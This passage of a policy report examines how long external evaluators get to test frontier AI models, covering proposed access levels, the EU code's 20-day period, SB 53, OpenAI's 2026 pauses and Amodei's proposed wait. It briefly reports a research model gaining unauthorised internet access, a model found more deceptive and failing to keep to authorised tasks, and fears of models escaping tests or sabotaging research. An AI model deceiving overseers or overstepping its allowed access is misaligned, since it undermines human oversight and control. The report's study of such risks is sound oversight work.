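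If most evaluators did this, the public would know far more about testing times. But it is uncomfortable for an evaluator to complain about a company whose next model it wants to test. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research, which found that people who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid results that might jeopardize their future access. They also argue that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. If a contract or law set a clear minimum testing time, evaluators would not have to negotiate for time before each release.

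### What longer testing allows and what it costs

Neither figure comes with data showing that 20 days is better than 10 or 40. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed argument for longer testing in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They compare types of access using published evaluations and other research, but do not measure how much more evaluators find with extra time.

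They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators have time for standard prompts, public benchmarks and basic red teaming, but usually not for designing a new test, building a scaffold for the model or repeating a run that failed. A longer period lets them do this work and repeat tests often enough for firmer statistics. They can also use the time to correct errors from faulty tests, which may make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is.

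Longer testing may delay the release, and it takes more of the developer's staff time because employees have to supervise the evaluators' access and answer their questions. The developer may also keep changing the model during four weeks of testing, so that the evaluators' results describe a version that nobody will use. Longer testing can also take up much of the evaluators' time. A single team giving 20 business days to each of the four systems OpenAI launched in January and February 2025 would have needed 16 weeks.

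Charnock and colleagues assume that the evaluator's staff stays the same size, so more days always mean more expert hours. A developer could reply that twice as many people would need half as long. Adding people would speed up reading transcripts, but not tasks that must be done in order, such as finding a fault, fixing it and running the test again.

They propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

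| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Instructions built into the product, an outline of the training data, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
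| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word of an answer | Also detailed methods for internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access can save some time. An evaluator who sees only answers may need thousands of attempts to find a rare dangerous reply. If the reply is short, the evaluator can find it much sooner by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Charnock and colleagues therefore accept that a company unable to offer a long testing period can partly compensate with deeper access or more information. But they warn that evaluators with only a few days may be unable to use the extra access or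 information.

Developers worry that deeper access could reveal trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. A pilot in August 2026 made some progress on a related problem. The nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, and AVERI could not see Google's assets, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The proposed times are less convincing than the levels of access. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves evaluators "insufficient time to re-run or design bespoke evaluations", but they list at least 20 business days for it, a period they say elsewhere makes such work possible. They also treat the code's 20 days as a minimum that companies must provide for most evaluations, which is stricter than the code's wording.

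Their survey suggests that whatever minimum a rule sets, companies may not go beyond it. They found no frontier company that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. (Red teaming of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its release, but OpenAI was still developing the model and did not state how long any individual tester had access.)

### A fixed minimum or case-by-case decisions

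Competition is the main reason not to leave the decision to developers alone. The Financial Times' sources blamed it for the rush to release o3. A company that tests for four weeks may lose customers to one that tests for four days, even if both would prefer to test for longer. A rule that makes both wait would prevent this, but only if it covers most of the serious competitors. A voluntary code may not, because companies can refuse to sign it.

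A fixed minimum testing period also delays a harmless update as much as a dangerous new model, and it can hold back a repaired model that is safer than the one people are already using. A company could meet the minimum while giving testers poor access, or a late bug could take up much of the time, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A rule could instead count days from the last important change to the model. That would have protected METR's work better, but it would also discourage developers from fixing problems late in testing, because each fix would restart the count.

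As a compromise, the European code sets a normal period of 20 days that developers can shorten if they have a good reason. This fits the experience with o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max better than a rigid minimum would. The weakness is that developers are the first to judge whether their reasons are good, partly from their own benchmark scores. The AI Office can disagree, but by then the model may have been on the market for months.

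### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not set a testing period. It requires major developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bans misleading statements about whether they follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). When large developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far third parties were involved.

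The state can therefore hold a company to its own promises about testing. A developer that wrote a 20-day minimum into its framework could face penalties for releasing a model after 10 days of testing. OpenAI's framework contains no such minimum, so a short testing period does not violate it. The risk of penalties gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

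Johnston's group made one of the first allegations under the law, about OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that the model could not do this, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. A dispute over testing time under SB 53 would probably also depend on the wording of the company's framework.

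The federal government intervened more directly in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, The Information reported. Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The request postponed public access because of security concerns, but it was not a testing standard. Public information about it comes mainly from people who heard or read Altman's remarks to staff, and doesn't include what the government tested during the preview or what result would have made it refuse wider access. The request still shows that a government can influence the timing of a release without a law that specifies a number of days.

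OpenAI has since announced support for two California bills that would create a system for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It also wants developers to agree on voluntary standards, with or without government help.

### OpenAI's pauses and delays in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI defended faster testing, but in 2026 it repeatedly stopped or postponed work for safety reasons. When it announced on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it planned more testing before any release and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

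Later that month, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. More interruptions followed:

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or postponed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
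| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| From August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
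| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had fallen short in alignment tests |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported the decision to hold back the largest run. OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards, and the Wall Street Journal found that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

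Most of these decisions addressed risks other than the one in dispute in 2025. OpenAI paused training because a model might escape its test environment or cause harm while still inside the company. Longer pre-release testing would not have removed that danger. The September pause also stopped evaluations, so it is not an example of the company giving testers more time.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had more to do with release testing, but it does not contradict the 2025 claim either. OpenAI had always maintained that its tests could identify a dangerous model quickly, and it held Astra back when the model failed them. The duration of those tests is not public, so the case cannot show whether slow testing would have been necessary.

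OpenAI came closest to a retreat in its statement about slower releases. By November it required evidence-based safety arguments, and a review each time a model moved from research to staff use and from there to public release. In 2025 it had emphasised that tests needed to keep up with frequent improvements to its models, but it now accepted that some models would have to wait for its safety work. It did not say that automated tests had proved inadequate, or withdraw its claim that they save time.

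Outside evaluators did not necessarily get more time either. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September after a month of heightened concern about the model. OpenAI became more willing to delay a release, but it apparently used little of the delay to give Apollo more time.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Each company was still deciding for itself when a risk justified pausing.

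### Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is two to three times as long as the European period, which is for evaluating a model, mostly before its public release. Amodei's wait would instead apply to a company's internal use of a model for AI research, whether or not the public already had access to it.

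Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. With four weeks of testing, it might release the model on 29 March. Under a 60-day wait that began on 1 March, its own researchers could not use the model to build a successor until 30 April. The wait would give people time to find out whether the model might sabotage research or speed it up dangerously. METR thought release testing came too late to address this kind of danger. The wait would not guarantee biosecurity experts any extra time before the public release.

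Amodei's plan also included mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training, although he opposed a general pause. The outside testing could also delay releases, depending on how long it took. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A long compulsory wait could indeed be easier for a company that already has a strong model to sell than for a rival trying to catch up.
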